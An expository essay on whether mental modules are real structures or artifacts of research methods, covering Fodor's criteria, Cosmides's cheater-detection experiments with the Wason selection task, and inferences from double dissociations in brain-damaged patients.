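# Whether mental modules are real or artifacts of the methods used to find them

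## What a mental module is and how a method could create one

A mental module is a component of the mind that does a particular job and can work, fail or change to some degree independently of the rest. Psychologists and neuroscientists have proposed modules for language, number, faces, fear and much else. They infer these modules from how people perform on tasks, which abilities people lose after brain damage, patterns in test scores and brain scans. Critics reply that a unified system, in which one mechanism performs several tasks with shared resources, can often produce the same results. Where the critics are right, the module is an artifact of the method, and the system studied has no corresponding structure. Colombo (2013), in *Moving forward and beyond the modularity debate*, says the debate suffers from vague terms and especially from how little researchers agree about the proper empirical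 methods.

Some people lose the ability to recognize faces after a brain injury but keep their other abilities, a condition that neurologists call prosopagnosia. One explanation is that the brain has a component for faces and the injury destroyed it. Another is that people have a general system for telling similar things apart, and faces are the hardest things for it to distinguish because they all share one layout. Mild damage to such a system would produce the same pattern, in which the person has trouble recognizing faces but not chairs.

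Brain scans alone do not settle whether mental modules are real. Researchers once thought that the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain, processed only faces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) cites later work in which it also responded to cars and birds. This seems to count against a face module, but how strongly depends on which properties a module must have, and authors disagree widely about that.

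### Fodor's nine marks

The idea of mental parts is much older than the word "module". Around 1800 the neuroanatomist Franz Joseph Gall rejected the traditional broad faculties, such as memory and reason, which work on any subject matter. He proposed many specific powers instead, each with its own organ in the brain. *Faculties and Modularity* (Hufendiek and Wild, 2015) recounts how later schools explained the mind without faculties. The associationists of the nineteenth century used links between ideas, and the behaviourists of the twentieth used links between stimulus and behaviour. Faculties also lost support because Gall's phrenology was discredited, and because of an old objection, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that explaining reasoning by a faculty of reason merely describes the fact again. The idea of mental parts revived from the 1950s on, because the computer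 let theorists state what a component computes and by what steps.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor drew on both Gall and the computer. Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, set out the notion from which nearly all later ones depart. His nine marks of a module, with examples mostly from the Stanford entry, are these:

1. Domain specificity. The system handles a narrow range of inputs, such as colours, sentences or faces.
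2. Mandatory operation. The right stimulus switches it on and it runs to the end. A native speaker cannot hear English as mere noise.
3. Limited central accessibility. Its intermediate steps stay out of consciousness. A listener gets the meaning of a sentence and never notices the stages of sound and grammar that led to it.
4. Fast processing. It takes half a second or less. People can repeat speech aloud about 250 milliseconds behind the speaker.
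5. Informational encapsulation. While it processes its input, it cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind.
6. Shallow outputs. What it delivers is cheap to compute and fairly general: "dog" or "chair" perhaps, but hardly "proton".
7. Fixed neural architecture. Dedicated brain circuitry carries it out.
8. Characteristic breakdown. Damage can disable it and leave other systems nearly intact, as in prosopagnosia.
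9. Characteristic development. It matures on a schedule, as speech does: single words at about 12 months, complex grammar at about 24.

A system need not have all nine marks to be modular. Fodor declined to define the term, and by calling a system modular he meant that it was modular "to some interesting extent". But encapsulation is the most important mark.

Fodor (1985) gives his reason most clearly in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, a summary written two years after the book. He starts from the blink reflex. If an old friend who would never hurt you jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink even though you know you are safe, because the reflex has no access to what you know about your friend. Perception does more than a reflex, since it has to infer what is in front of the observer from incomplete sensory data, and such inferences need background information. Psychologists had concluded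 that everything a person knows must therefore be available to perception. Fodor points out that this does not follow, because perception might draw on only some background information. The need for inference rules out its using none, and visual illusions count against its using all of it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them.

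Fodor pictures a module as a special-purpose computer with its own database. It can use that database and its current input, but it has no access to at least some of the information in the rest of the mind. This encapsulation would explain several other marks of a module. A system with little to consult can be fast, a system without access to the person's wishes will run whether or not the person wants it to, and a system that does little computation produces shallow outputs. Encapsulation also matters for method, because if perception is sealed off, a psychologist can study it without a theory of the whole mind. Fodor thought that thinking in general is not encapsulated, since almost anything a person knows can bear on what to believe, and he was pessimistic about a science of it. Researchers therefore have a motive to hope for modules that is separate from any evidence that they exist.

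The evidence for encapsulation is more mixed than the illusion suggests. In the McGurk effect, people who watch a mouth say "ga" while a loudspeaker plays "ba" hear "da". Speech perception therefore seems to use visual information, which would mean it is not encapsulated. A defender can answer that the speech module takes in both sound and sight, so the visual information does not come from outside the module. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this answer plausible for speech but not for the double flash illusion, in which two beeps make one flash look like two, because no single specialised system plausibly covers flashes and beeps. Without some limit on this answer, a theorist could always widen the module to include whatever information turned out to influence it, and no experiment would count against encapsulation.

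### Looser definitions

Others kept the word but changed the requirements. Coltheart (1999), in *Modularity and cognition*, reduced them to one, calling a system modular "when and only when it is domain-specific". Whether the system is also innate, fast or encapsulated then has to be investigated case by case. He defended the change partly by arguing that Fodor had never proposed necessary conditions. That is a fair reading of Fodor's 1983 book, but by 1985 Fodor was calling encapsulation essential.

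The philosopher Peter Carruthers had a different motive, which was to defend massive modularity, the thesis that the whole mind consists of modules, including the parts that reason and plan. Fodor had argued that those parts could not be encapsulated. Carruthers agreed in 2006 that they could not be modules in Fodor's sense, so he weakened the definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his first list keeps at most five of the nine marks, and he then drops domain specificity, automatic operation and the requirement that modules share no brain circuitry. A module in his sense is a system that can break down separately and whose inner workings are inaccessible to the rest of the mind. It may use some information from outside, but not all of it.

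The most permissive definition of a module comes from evolutionary psychology. In *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), Barrett and Kurzban define modules by functional specialisation, meaning that natural selection shaped the mechanism to do a certain job. On this definition, a system can lack one of Fodor's marks and still be a module. Barrett and Kurzban also separate two marks that readers tend to merge. Domain specificity concerns which inputs a module accepts, and encapsulation concerns whether anything outside the module can interfere with its processing. A system might therefore have access to a great deal of information in the mind and still process only what arrives in the right format.

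Because of these differences, the same finding can count differently under each definition. The response of the fusiform face area to cars and birds counts directly against dedicated face circuitry, Fodor's seventh mark. Coltheart could still call the area a module if faces, cars and birds formed one narrow domain, such as things an observer has learned to tell apart individually, but it would no longer be a module for faces. On Carruthers's definition, two modules might share the area. Barrett and Kurzban would expect some response to other objects, because on their view a mechanism processes any input with the right form, including things it did not evolve to handle. Prosopagnosia is good evidence for a part that can fail separately, which is most of what Carruthers requires, but it is not evidence for encapsulation. A patient's failure to recognise faces does not show whether beliefs influence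 how healthy people see them.

The looser the definition of a module, the less informative a positive finding is. Barrett and Kurzban more or less accept this. They regard every brain system as modular in that it carries out specific tasks, and they call asking whether a system is modular "not useful" compared with asking what it computes and how. That may be good advice for someone studying one system. But the critics' question still applies under the looser definition, because one can still ask whether faces and cars are processed by one mechanism or two.

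In *What are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development?*, Butterfill (2007) objects to defining modules by lists of properties. His example is Ken Cheng's study of disoriented rats, which work out where they are from the shape of their surroundings and ignore other landmarks, although they use those landmarks for other purposes. Cheng explained this by a module for location that takes in only geometric information. Butterfill argues that if "module" just means "encapsulated system", Cheng has labelled the rats' limitation without explaining it, which is the old complaint against faculties. Others have challenged Cheng's results, but the point does not depend on them. A claim about a module is useful when it goes beyond the finding that prompted it, for instance by predicting what else will fail when the module does.

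### Why modularity comes in degrees

Fodor thought that modularity should come in degrees. Two decades earlier, Herbert Simon, a theorist of organisations and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, had supplied a precise way to think about this. He called a system nearly decomposable when its elements interact strongly within parts and weakly between them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, where thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. In a table of how readily heat flows between each pair of cubicles, with cubicles from the same room listed together, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal. Every number outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some small number ε.

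A small invented case shows what follows. Let there be two rooms, each with two cubicles. Heat passes between the cubicles of one room at a rate a = 1 per hour for each degree of difference, and between each cubicle and its neighbour across the thick wall at a rate ε = 0.01. Write A and B for the average temperatures of the rooms. Flows inside a room do not alter its average, so

dA/dt = ε(B − A) and dB/dt = ε(A − B).

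Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the temperature gap between the rooms shrinks at the rate 2ε. A gap inside a room shrinks at roughly 2a, a hundred times faster. After a minute, all four cubicles still have nearly their own temperatures. After three hours, the gaps inside the rooms are below 1 per cent of their original size, while the gap between the rooms is still at 94 per cent. After ten days, that gap is also below 1 per cent. An observer might count four parts, two or one, depending on when she reads the thermometers, and none of these counts is an artifact.

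Simon concluded that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and that in the long run it depends on them only through aggregates, such as a room's average temperature. On this account, a mental module is a block in the table. Fodor's modules are near one extreme, where almost none of a person's beliefs affect perception. At the other extreme is a unified system, where no ordering of the elements reveals any blocks. Most disputes are about systems between these extremes, where the number of modules depends partly on how small we require ε to be.

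Simon also left open whether people understand the world because so much of it is nearly decomposable, or whether it only looks that way because they fail to notice or understand the parts that are not. Nobody has a table for a mind like the building's complete table of heat flows, and behaviour alone cannot supply one. Fodor makes a related point about two machines that can both add. One does it in a single step, perhaps by measuring a voltage, and the other assembles the sum from many smaller operations. Their answers are identical, so telling them apart requires looking inside or adding assumptions about how the inner parts affect what can be measured.

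### Three ways a result can depend on the method

A method may create the appearance of a module where none exists. Suppose a psychologist tests 300 people on memory for faces, and their scores run smoothly from very poor to excellent. She gives the scores to a program and tells it to find two groups. It finds two, with averages of 35 and 70, and she concludes that some people have a working face module and others do not. But the program would have returned two groups from any spread of scores. She could expose this artifact with a null control, a comparison case without the structure in question. Here, that means running the program on invented scores that have no groups in them and seeing whether it still reports two.

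In other cases the structure is real, but the method has picked one of several equally good ways to divide it. Imagine four memory tests: words recalled at once, words recalled after a day, faces recalled at once, and faces recalled after a day. People who do well on one test tend to do well on any other that shares its material or its delay, and the two tendencies are equally strong. Scores on tests that share neither are unrelated. A program that must sort the tests into two pairs can group them by material, as Gall divided the mind, or by delay, which is closer to the old broad faculties. The pattern in the scores is real, but both groupings fit it equally well, so the choice between them is a choice of description. Neither pair of "modules" is identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions do not determine it uniquely.

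A method can also miss a structure that is there. For example, a patch of brain might contain a thousand cells that respond only to faces and, scattered among them, a thousand that respond only to cars. A scanner that averages over the whole patch would register the same response to both, and the researcher would wrongly report one general-purpose area. The same problem arises with the fusiform face area, where a shared response to faces and cars could come from shared cells or from separate cells too close together for the scanner to tell apart. Failing to find modules is therefore weak evidence against them until someone has shown that the method would have detected them.

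The same question arises for artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. A network consists of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and uses the sum to compute its output, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, over a great many examples, to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. In an ordinary network nobody assigns functions to individual units, so the trained network, like a brain, comes without a list of parts. Researchers use tools such as sparse autoencoders to split its activations into candidate parts, which may be real parts of the network or artifacts of the tool. Unlike a neurologist, a researcher studying a network can read every activation, silence any unit, retrain the network from a different random start, or test her tool on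 a network whose structure she designed.

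## The cheater-detection module and the task used to find it

In a social exchange, a person gives something up or meets a requirement to receive a benefit, and a cheater takes the benefit without doing either. The psychologist Leda Cosmides proposed that people have a module for detecting cheaters. She based the proposal on a single puzzle, the selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Her critics reply that people without such a module would get the same scores on the puzzle.

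### The four cards

Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) give a standard abstract version of the selection task in *Relevance theory explains the selection task*. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, G, 7 and 8. Participants must pick exactly the cards they need to turn over to judge whether this rule is true: if there is an A on one side, there is a 7 on the other. Only a card with an A and a number other than 7 can break the rule.

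- The A might have the wrong number on its back, so one must turn it.
- The G cannot break the rule, because the rule covers only cards with an A.
- The 7 cannot break it either. An A on the back would fit the rule, and so would any other letter, since the rule allows other letters to go with a 7.
- The 8 might have an A on its back, so one must turn it.

Psychologists write such a rule as "if P, then Q". Here P means that a card has an A and Q means that it has a 7, so the cards are P, not-P, Q and not-Q. The correct choice is P and not-Q, but only about 10 per cent of people make it. Most choose the A and the 7, or the A alone.

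People do much better with some other rules. When the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, about 75 per cent correctly check the beer drinker and the under-age person. For years the usual explanation was that students were familiar with under-age drinking, so a case that breaks the rule came easily to mind. Cosmides instead thought they did well because the rule sets a requirement for getting a benefit.

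### Cosmides's experiments

To separate the two explanations, Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, used rules that no student could have met before. One was that if a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo on his face. She put this rule into two stories about an invented culture. In one, cassava root was a rationed benefit, and a man needed the tattoo to earn it. In the other, the rule only described a pattern. Men with tattoos lived in a different place from men without them, and perhaps ate the food most available there.

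Someone looking for cheaters in the first story would check two of the four cards. The man eating cassava root has taken the benefit and may not have earned it, and the man without a tattoo has not met the requirement and may be eating cassava root anyway. The other two men cannot be cheating, because one is eating something else and the other has a tattoo. The two cards to check are P and not-Q, so a person who cares only about cheating will give the logically correct answer without reasoning logically.

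Cosmides also switched the two halves of the rule, so that it read "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." The logically correct cards are still P and not-Q, but these are now the tattooed man and the man who is not eating cassava root, neither of whom can have cheated. The possible cheaters are the same two men as before, but their cards are now Q and not-P, a pair people almost never choose on other versions of the task.

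The table gives the percentage of people who chose the two "possible cheater" cards, or the cards in the same logical positions when the story involved no exchange.

| Experiments | Order of the rule | Cards counted | Exchange story | Comparison story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Standard | P and not-Q | 75%, 71% | 21%, 25% (description) |
| 3 and 4 | Switched | not-P and Q | 67%, 75% | 4%, 0% (description) |
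| 5 and 6 | Standard | P and not-Q | 75%, 80% | 30%, 45% (permission without exchange) |
| 8 and 9 | Switched | not-P and Q | 65%, 80% | 0%, 10% (permission without exchange) |

Each of the first four experiments had 24 Harvard students. Of the 48 who saw a switched exchange rule, only one chose the logically correct cards. This rules out the idea that stories about exchange simply help people to be logical. Familiarity doesn't explain the results either, since the students did as well on an unfamiliar rule about tattoos and cassava root as other students had done on the drinking rule.

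However, the switched rules do not exclude every alternative explanation. A reader might take the switched rule to mean that a man with a tattoo *may* eat cassava root and that other men may not. That reader should pick the cassava eater and the man without a tattoo. Cosmides agrees that people supply the missing "may" and attributes this to the module, but it could equally come from an ordinary understanding of the story.

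The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had proposed a broader mechanism of this kind in 1985. They argued that people learn a general schema for permission, in which taking a certain action requires first satisfying a precondition. The schema covers all exchanges of this sort, as well as many permissions that involve no exchange. It leads people to check those who took the action and those who did not satisfy the precondition. In the first four experiments, this gives the same answers as cheater detection, as long as people read the "may" into the rule.

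Experiments 5 and 6 therefore compared exchanges with other permissions. One rule was that any student assigned to Grover High School must live in Grover City. In the exchange story, Grover High was the better school and living in Grover City was a cost. In the comparison story, the schools and towns were equally good, and the rule helped the Board of Education decide how many teachers each school needed. P and not-Q were chosen by 75 per cent of students who read the exchange story and 30 per cent of those who read the comparison story. With the cassava rule and a similar rule about duiker meat, the figures were 80 and 45 per cent. Removing the Board's purpose from the school story in Experiment 7 made no significant difference.

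These results count against a schema that treats all permissions alike, but the stories differed in more than costs and benefits. The exchange version of the school problem hinted that someone had cheated on purpose, while the comparison version suggested a careless mistake. The 45 per cent is also well above the usual score for an abstract rule, so people can do fairly well on a permission rule that involves no exchange.

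Experiments 8 and 9 are harder to interpret because their switched rules left out the word "may". The switched school rule, for instance, was that a student who lives in Grover City "is to be assigned" to Grover High, which could be read as an order. Someone who reads it that way should choose P and not-Q instead. Cosmides considers this possibility and answers that Cheng and Holyoak have no principled reason to say that people supply "may" in one story but not in the other. This is a fair objection to their theory, but it does not show how the participants read the rule.

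### From the scores to a module

Cosmides starts from models in evolutionary biology, which imply that exchange cannot evolve in a species whose members cannot detect cheaters, because those who keep helping cheaters lose out. Humans do exchange things, so their ancestors must have been able to detect cheaters. Cosmides argues that natural selection would have produced a specialised procedure for this, which represents situations in terms of costs and benefits and directs attention to anyone who has taken a benefit or has not paid a cost. Such a procedure should work on unfamiliar exchanges, work the same way whether the rule states the benefit or the cost first, and stay inactive when there is no exchange. She concludes that the procedure exists because the experimental results roughly fit this pattern and the general mechanisms she considered do not predict it.

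Cosmides infers a module in the looser sense of a mechanism specialised for one job. The card task gives no evidence that the mechanism is encapsulated. She acknowledges that the experiments do not test whether it is innate, and defends that claim as plausible.

The inference from the scores to the module works by eliminating rival explanations, so its strength depends on how complete the list of rivals is. Earlier experiments gave it some support. By Cosmides's count, all 16 experiments with standard exchange rules had found large improvements over abstract rules, whereas 14 of 19 experiments with other everyday rules had found none. If only exchange rules reliably make the task easier, a mechanism for exchange is a natural explanation, but critics disputed that only exchange rules do so.

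### Whether the task creates the effect

Sperber and colleagues attribute the scores to how people understand sentences. On their account, people who read a rule infer its consequences, starting with the easiest, and stop once they feel they have learned enough to make the rule worth reading. They then choose the cards that would test those consequences. One easy consequence of the abstract rule is that a card with an A will have a 7 on its back, and people who infer this choose the A. Another is that some cards have both an A and a 7, and people who infer this choose the A and the 7. These are the two common wrong answers. To get the right answer, people have to think of a less obvious consequence, that no card has an A without a 7.

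A story can make that consequence easy to think of. People have little reason to care about an A without a 7, but a story can be about a drinker who is under age or a man who takes cassava root without earning it. On this view, people need no special mechanism for detecting cheating. Sperber and colleagues predicted that a suitable rule and context could produce correct answers in any subject matter, and they report four experiments that support this, all with descriptive rules. Those results weaken the argument by elimination, because they show that people can answer correctly without a rule about exchange. They leave open whether people also have a cheater detector, and Sperber and colleagues allow that rules about duties and rights may call on specialised abilities.

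An older result also shows that a high score may not reflect better reasoning. In 1972 Jonathan Evans reported that about 60 per cent of people choose correctly when the second half of the rule is negative, as in "if there is an A on one side, there is not a 7 on the other". The correct cards to turn are then the A and the 7. A person who picks the two cards mentioned in the rule will therefore fail the ordinary version and pass this one without reasoning any better.

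Another objection, made by Fodor (2000) in *Why we are so good at catching cheaters*, is that a rule about what people must do has a different logical structure from a description. A description claims that two things go together, and the checker has to find out whether that is true. A requirement takes the rule for granted and demands something of certain people. For example, if a man eats cassava root, he is required to have a tattoo. This gives the checker an immediate reason to look at men without tattoos. If Fodor is right, an experiment that compares a rule about exchange with a description changes the logic of the problem as well as its subject.

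This objection has some force against the first four experiments, although Cosmides asked people to look for violations in every problem, including those with descriptive rules. It is much weaker against Experiments 5 and 6, where both stories used the same "must" rule and the scores still differed. Another problem for Fodor's explanation is that a rule's logical form does not settle which cards people choose. In *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues gave people the same rule either as a description or as a requirement. With either form, they could get more people to choose P and Q or more people to choose P and not-Q.

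There is a further question of whether the task measures reasoning at all. Sperber and colleagues point out that the common "wrong" answers would often serve quite well for judging a rule. Let p be the probability that the A card breaks the rule and q the probability that the 8 card does, and suppose that these are independent. Someone who turns only the A, and calls the rule false if that card breaks it and true otherwise, is right when the A card breaks the rule or when neither card does. The probability of being right is therefore

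r = p + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − q + pq.

When p and q are both 0.5, r is 0.75. In everyday life r is usually higher, because cases of P are more likely to expose a false rule than cases of not-Q. To find out whether ravens are black, one should look at ravens, not at the countless things that are not black. Yet a person who turns over only the A fails the task. *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task* (Oaksford and Chater, 1995) offers a similar account, in which people choose the cards they expect to be most informative about the rule.

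Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby defended the task in 2000. They argued that when a problem closely fits a specialised system, that system takes over from general comprehension, so the task can still reveal it. Sperber and Girotto replied in *Use or misuse of the selection task?* that some of the exchange versions had become a different and much simpler exercise. If the story makes clear that a cheater is someone who takes the benefit without meeting the requirement, people can use that definition to pick out the possible cheaters and ignore the "if … then" rule. That would also explain why switching the rule has so little effect. In a later paper, Sperber and Girotto argue that researchers have not yet properly tested Cosmides's hypothesis because the evidence relies so heavily on this task.

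### Intention, benefit and the patient R.M.

Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) answered with finer comparisons, keeping the exchange rule but varying the circumstances of the possible violation. If the mechanism evolved to identify cheaters, it should respond to people who break a rule on purpose and gain by it, because an accident is little help in deciding whom to trust. People were less likely to look for violations when these would be accidental, when the violator would gain nothing, or when the situation made cheating difficult. This is hard to explain if people search for violations of every "must" rule, since the rule itself didn't change. It is weaker evidence against the relevance account, because an accident that benefits nobody is also less interesting to a reader. To tell cheater detection and relevance apart, researchers would need to measure how relevant people find each violation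 and then see whether exchange still makes a difference.

The other reply uses evidence from brain damage. People also do well on precaution rules, such as "If you work with toxic chemicals, then you have to wear a safety mask". Breaking such a rule doesn't involve cheating anyone, so Cosmides and Tooby proposed a second specialised mechanism for managing hazards. Critics could reasonably see this as adding a module for each kind of rule that people find easy. But if one mechanism handles both precaution rules and rules about cheating, damage to it should affect reasoning about both.

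Stone, Cosmides and colleagues (2002), in *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange*, tested a patient known as R.M. on problems about social exchange and problems about precautions. A bicycle accident at age 25 had damaged his orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the front of his temporal lobes, and cut off the main input to the amygdala on both sides. He solved 70 per cent of the precaution problems but only 38.9 per cent of the exchange problems. The 37 people in the comparison group averaged 71.0 and 69.8 per cent respectively. Two other patients with overlapping damage, R.B. and B.G., also did about equally well on both kinds of problem.

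The researchers had matched the exchange and precaution problems closely for length, logical form and difficulty. The exchange problems R.M. got wrong were not especially the ones other people found hard. His result therefore counts against any account in which a single process, whether comprehension or reasoning about "must" rules, handles both kinds of problem. The comparison also avoids the weakness of comparing exchanges with descriptions, because precaution rules have the same form as exchange rules and healthy people find them equally easy.

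The evidence is still thin, since it comes from one man's answers to 18 exchange problems. He solved seven, and if he had solved three more, the gap between his two scores would have been about 14 points, little more than one standard deviation from the average gap in the comparison group.

R.M.'s difficulty may also have extended beyond detecting cheaters. He scored 80 per cent on a test of noticing when someone has unintentionally said something awkward, and 82 per cent on recognising words for mental states, such as "know" and "imagine". Spotting a cheater requires thinking about what other people want and intend, whereas checking whether someone is wearing a safety mask does not. A general problem with understanding people could have lowered his exchange scores without affecting his precaution scores. R.B. and B.G. cannot help rule this out, because both scored at least 96 per cent on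 the same two tests. A patient who shared R.M.'s trouble with understanding other people's minds but could still detect cheaters would be more telling. Stone and colleagues instead call for a patient who reasons well about exchanges and badly about precautions.

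## Inferring modules from selective brain damage

A patient with the reverse of R.M.'s pattern would complete a pair of opposite cases. Such pairs are the main evidence for modules in neuropsychology, the study of how brain damage affects mental abilities. One patient alone is weaker evidence, because the injury may have reduced something that both tasks require but one requires more of. This can happen even when healthy people find the two tasks equally easy.

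### Why researchers want a second patient

Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, makes it hard to tell things apart by sight. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber pointed out in 1955 that even if a patient with this damage can still tell things apart by touch, the temporal lobes may not serve vision in particular. Touch might depend on them too but be harder to disrupt. Davies (2010) explains in *Double Dissociation* that Teuber had in mind Karl Lashley's experiments on rats. Rats had serious trouble with a complex maze after losing more than 15 per cent of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, no matter which part was removed. Their habit of running a simpler maze survived losses of up to 50 per cent. A rat that had lost 30 per cent would therefore fail the complex maze but run the simpler one, even if the same tissue served both.

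Teuber wanted a second patient to rule out the possibility that one function is merely easier to disrupt than another. In his definition of a double dissociation, one patient performs normally on task I and badly on task II, and another patient, with damage in a different place, shows the reverse. If touch were merely harder to disrupt than sight, no injury should destroy touch and spare sight. Later researchers wanted to know how the mind is organised rather than where in the brain each function is, so they dropped the requirement about where the damage is and inferred separate modules from the two patterns of scores.

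Researchers have usually given less weight to abilities that fail together. Patients with Gerstmann syndrome, for example, have trouble with arithmetic, telling left from right and other tasks that seem unrelated. According to *Discovery Problem and Cognitive Neuropsychology*, psychologists looked for a link between these problems until it turned out that each can occur without the others. The abilities depend on neighbouring patches of brain, so one injury often damages several.

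### H.M. and K.F.

In the 1960s most psychologists thought that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. The patient H.M. fitted this model. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, he could not commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits in order, or five backwards. On this model, he had lost something that only long-term memory needs.

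The patient K.F. did not fit the theory that information must pass through a short-term store to reach long-term memory. A head injury had damaged his left parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, and when he heard two digits he could recall only the first. Yet he did normally on a standard test of learning paired items, which requires long-term memory. When the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington first described the case to her colleague Tim Shallice, he told her that it was "theoretically impossible". If the theory were right, K.F. should have been unable to learn anything new.

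K.F.'s case is evidence against the old model even without H.M.'s. Together, the two cases support the further claim that each kind of memory has some part that can fail while the other kind keeps working. Davies says the evidence shifted support towards models in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken words.

That store seems to be narrower than the term "short-term memory" implies. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* (Paulesu, Shallice and colleagues, 2017) describes J.B., a patient much like K.F. She could repeat only about three spoken digits, or two or three spoken letters. But her memory for meaningful sounds was normal, and she got 90 per cent right when she saw strings of four digits.

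### K.T. and W.B.

The second pair concerns reading aloud. English has regular words such as "mint", which follow the usual rules of pronunciation, and irregular ones such as "pint", which break them. Psychologists also use non-words such as "slint", which nobody has seen before but most readers can pronounce. K.T., whom Rosaleen McCarthy and Warrington described in 1986, read 100 per cent of regular words correctly but only 47 per cent of irregular ones. W.B., whom Elaine Funnell described in 1983, read about 90 per cent of real words but could not read even the simplest non-words.

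The standard explanation is that skilled readers have two routes from print to speech. They can look up the whole word in a mental dictionary or convert its letters into sounds by rule. Either route works for "mint", but "pint" needs the dictionary and "slint" needs the rules. In surface dyslexia, the dictionary route fails, so the reader falls back on the rules and pronounces "pint" to rhyme with "mint". In phonological dyslexia, the reader loses the rules and can still read familiar words but not new ones. K.T. fits the first description and W.B. the second, though neither fits perfectly. K.T. still read almost half of the irregular words, so the dictionary route must have partly survived.

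In *Frequency and Consistency Effects in a Pure Surface Dyslexic Patient*, Patterson and Behrmann (1997) studied a similar patient, M.P., more closely and reached a different explanation. M.P. read better when words with similar spellings had more consistent pronunciations, and this effect was parallel for regular words, irregular words and non-words. Patterson and Behrmann thought that a single procedure, sensitive by degrees to how common and how consistent a spelling is, would explain this better than separate routes. Comparing scores for two categories of words can therefore make a gradual difficulty look like a sharp division.

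W.B.'s pattern also has a rival explanation. People who cannot read non-words tend to have trouble with speech sounds, such as picking out the first sound of a spoken non-word. This trouble may be what causes their reading difficulty, with the reading rules intact. In *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, Nickels, Howard and Best (2012) respond with the patient H.B., whose trouble with speech sounds was as severe as that of many such people but who read non-words with normal speed and accuracy, so trouble with speech sounds does not always cause trouble reading non-words. Two years earlier, Davies had written that patients like H.B. "are not found". A single patient was enough to overturn that generalisation, but H.B.'s case does not show what caused W.B.'s difficulty.

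### What the inference assumes

Neuropsychologists make three assumptions when they infer the structure of a healthy mind from these patients. The first is modularity, which means that the normal mind consists of somewhat independent components. They assume only that some modules exist and use the patients' scores to help decide which, so the reasoning is less circular than it may seem. But someone who doubts that the mind has any modules will need other evidence.

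Subtractivity is the assumption that brain damage can remove or impair components but cannot add new ones. If damage could add components, a patient's remaining abilities might come from ones that no healthy person has. The assumption still allows patients to use old components in new ways. Someone with J.B.'s problem, for example, might imagine writing down a telephone number and then read it back. These workarounds can make a patient's scores misleading, so Nickels and colleagues insist that researchers replicate a striking result before relying on it.

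Some theorists reject the view of the mind that subtractivity assumes. Guiral (2026), in *Systemic neuropsychology*, defines a mental function by the result it achieves, whichever parts of the brain achieve it. After an injury, the brain may reorganise and reach the same result by other means. On this view, a patient's symptoms reflect a change in the whole system, so researchers cannot infer how the healthy system works from what is missing. The proposal is theoretical, but it raises a question that researchers can test in particular patients.

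Paulesu and colleagues tested it in J.B. On the standard account, people hold spoken words in a short-term store near the junction of the left temporal and parietal lobes. They refresh the store by silently repeating the words, which involves Broca's area in the left frontal lobe. J.B.'s store had failed, but she could still judge rhymes. The researchers scanned her brain while she decided which letters rhymed with "B" and, for comparison, while she judged the shapes of unfamiliar characters. Broca's area was the main site of activity in the rhyming task, as the account predicts, and the researchers found no remaining function at the damaged junction.

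This supports subtractivity for one ability in one patient, but it does not settle what J.B. had lost. Bradley Buchsbaum and Mark D'Esposito have argued that the damaged area connects speech perception with speech production and is not a memory store. On that view, too, Broca's area could work normally after the injury.

The third assumption is universality, that all healthy people have the same mental architecture. H.M. and K.F. were different people, and nobody had tested them before they were injured. If K.F.'s memory had always had an unusual layout, comparing the two would reveal little about anyone else. Injuries can differ even if healthy people share an architecture, so many neuropsychologists study patients one at a time, because an average over ten patients with different injuries might describe none of them.

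Researchers also have to assume, as Davies makes explicit, that there is a fair chance that separate modules occupy separate parts of the brain. If two modules used intermingled tissue, almost any injury would damage both, and double dissociations would hardly ever occur. For the same reason, failing to find a double dissociation is poor evidence that there aren't two modules.

Silveri (2025), in *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology*, notes that stroke damage follows the blood supply, which may not match the boundaries between functions. She recommends studying degenerative diseases that spread through connected networks. In semantic dementia, for example, people gradually lose their knowledge of words and objects, first the details and then the general features, while their memory for events can survive. Silveri argues that abilities lost together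 in such a disease probably belong together, so researchers should give associations more weight than they have so far. This inference is more plausible here than it was for Gerstmann syndrome, although connected parts of a network may still do different jobs.

### How one damaged resource can imitate two modules

Even if all these assumptions hold, two patients with opposite patterns may have damage to the same component. Shallice showed how in 1988. Suppose that two tasks draw on one resource, such as a pool of working brain cells. Task II uses the whole pool, so every loss lowers the score. Task I needs only part of the pool, so a modest loss hardly matters, but a large one is disastrous. With invented numbers, the scores might look like this:

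| | Resource left | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Patient A | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| Patient B | 20% | 10% | 20% |

A resource artefact is a dissociation that arises because two tasks draw differently on one damaged resource. For example, patient B has less of the resource than patient A, but A does better on task I than on task II, and B does the reverse. A researcher who looked only at which task each patient did better would report a double dissociation and infer two modules. The clue that there is only one resource is that A does better than B on both tasks.

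Shallice therefore proposed a stricter pattern, in which A does significantly better than B on task I and B does significantly better than A on task II. A single resource cannot produce this pattern if having more of it never lowers a score, because A would need to have more of the resource left than B to do better on task I, but less than B to do worse on task II. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* defends the same reasoning in research on unconscious perception, provided that researchers know which direction counts as better on each measure, as they nearly always do with patients.

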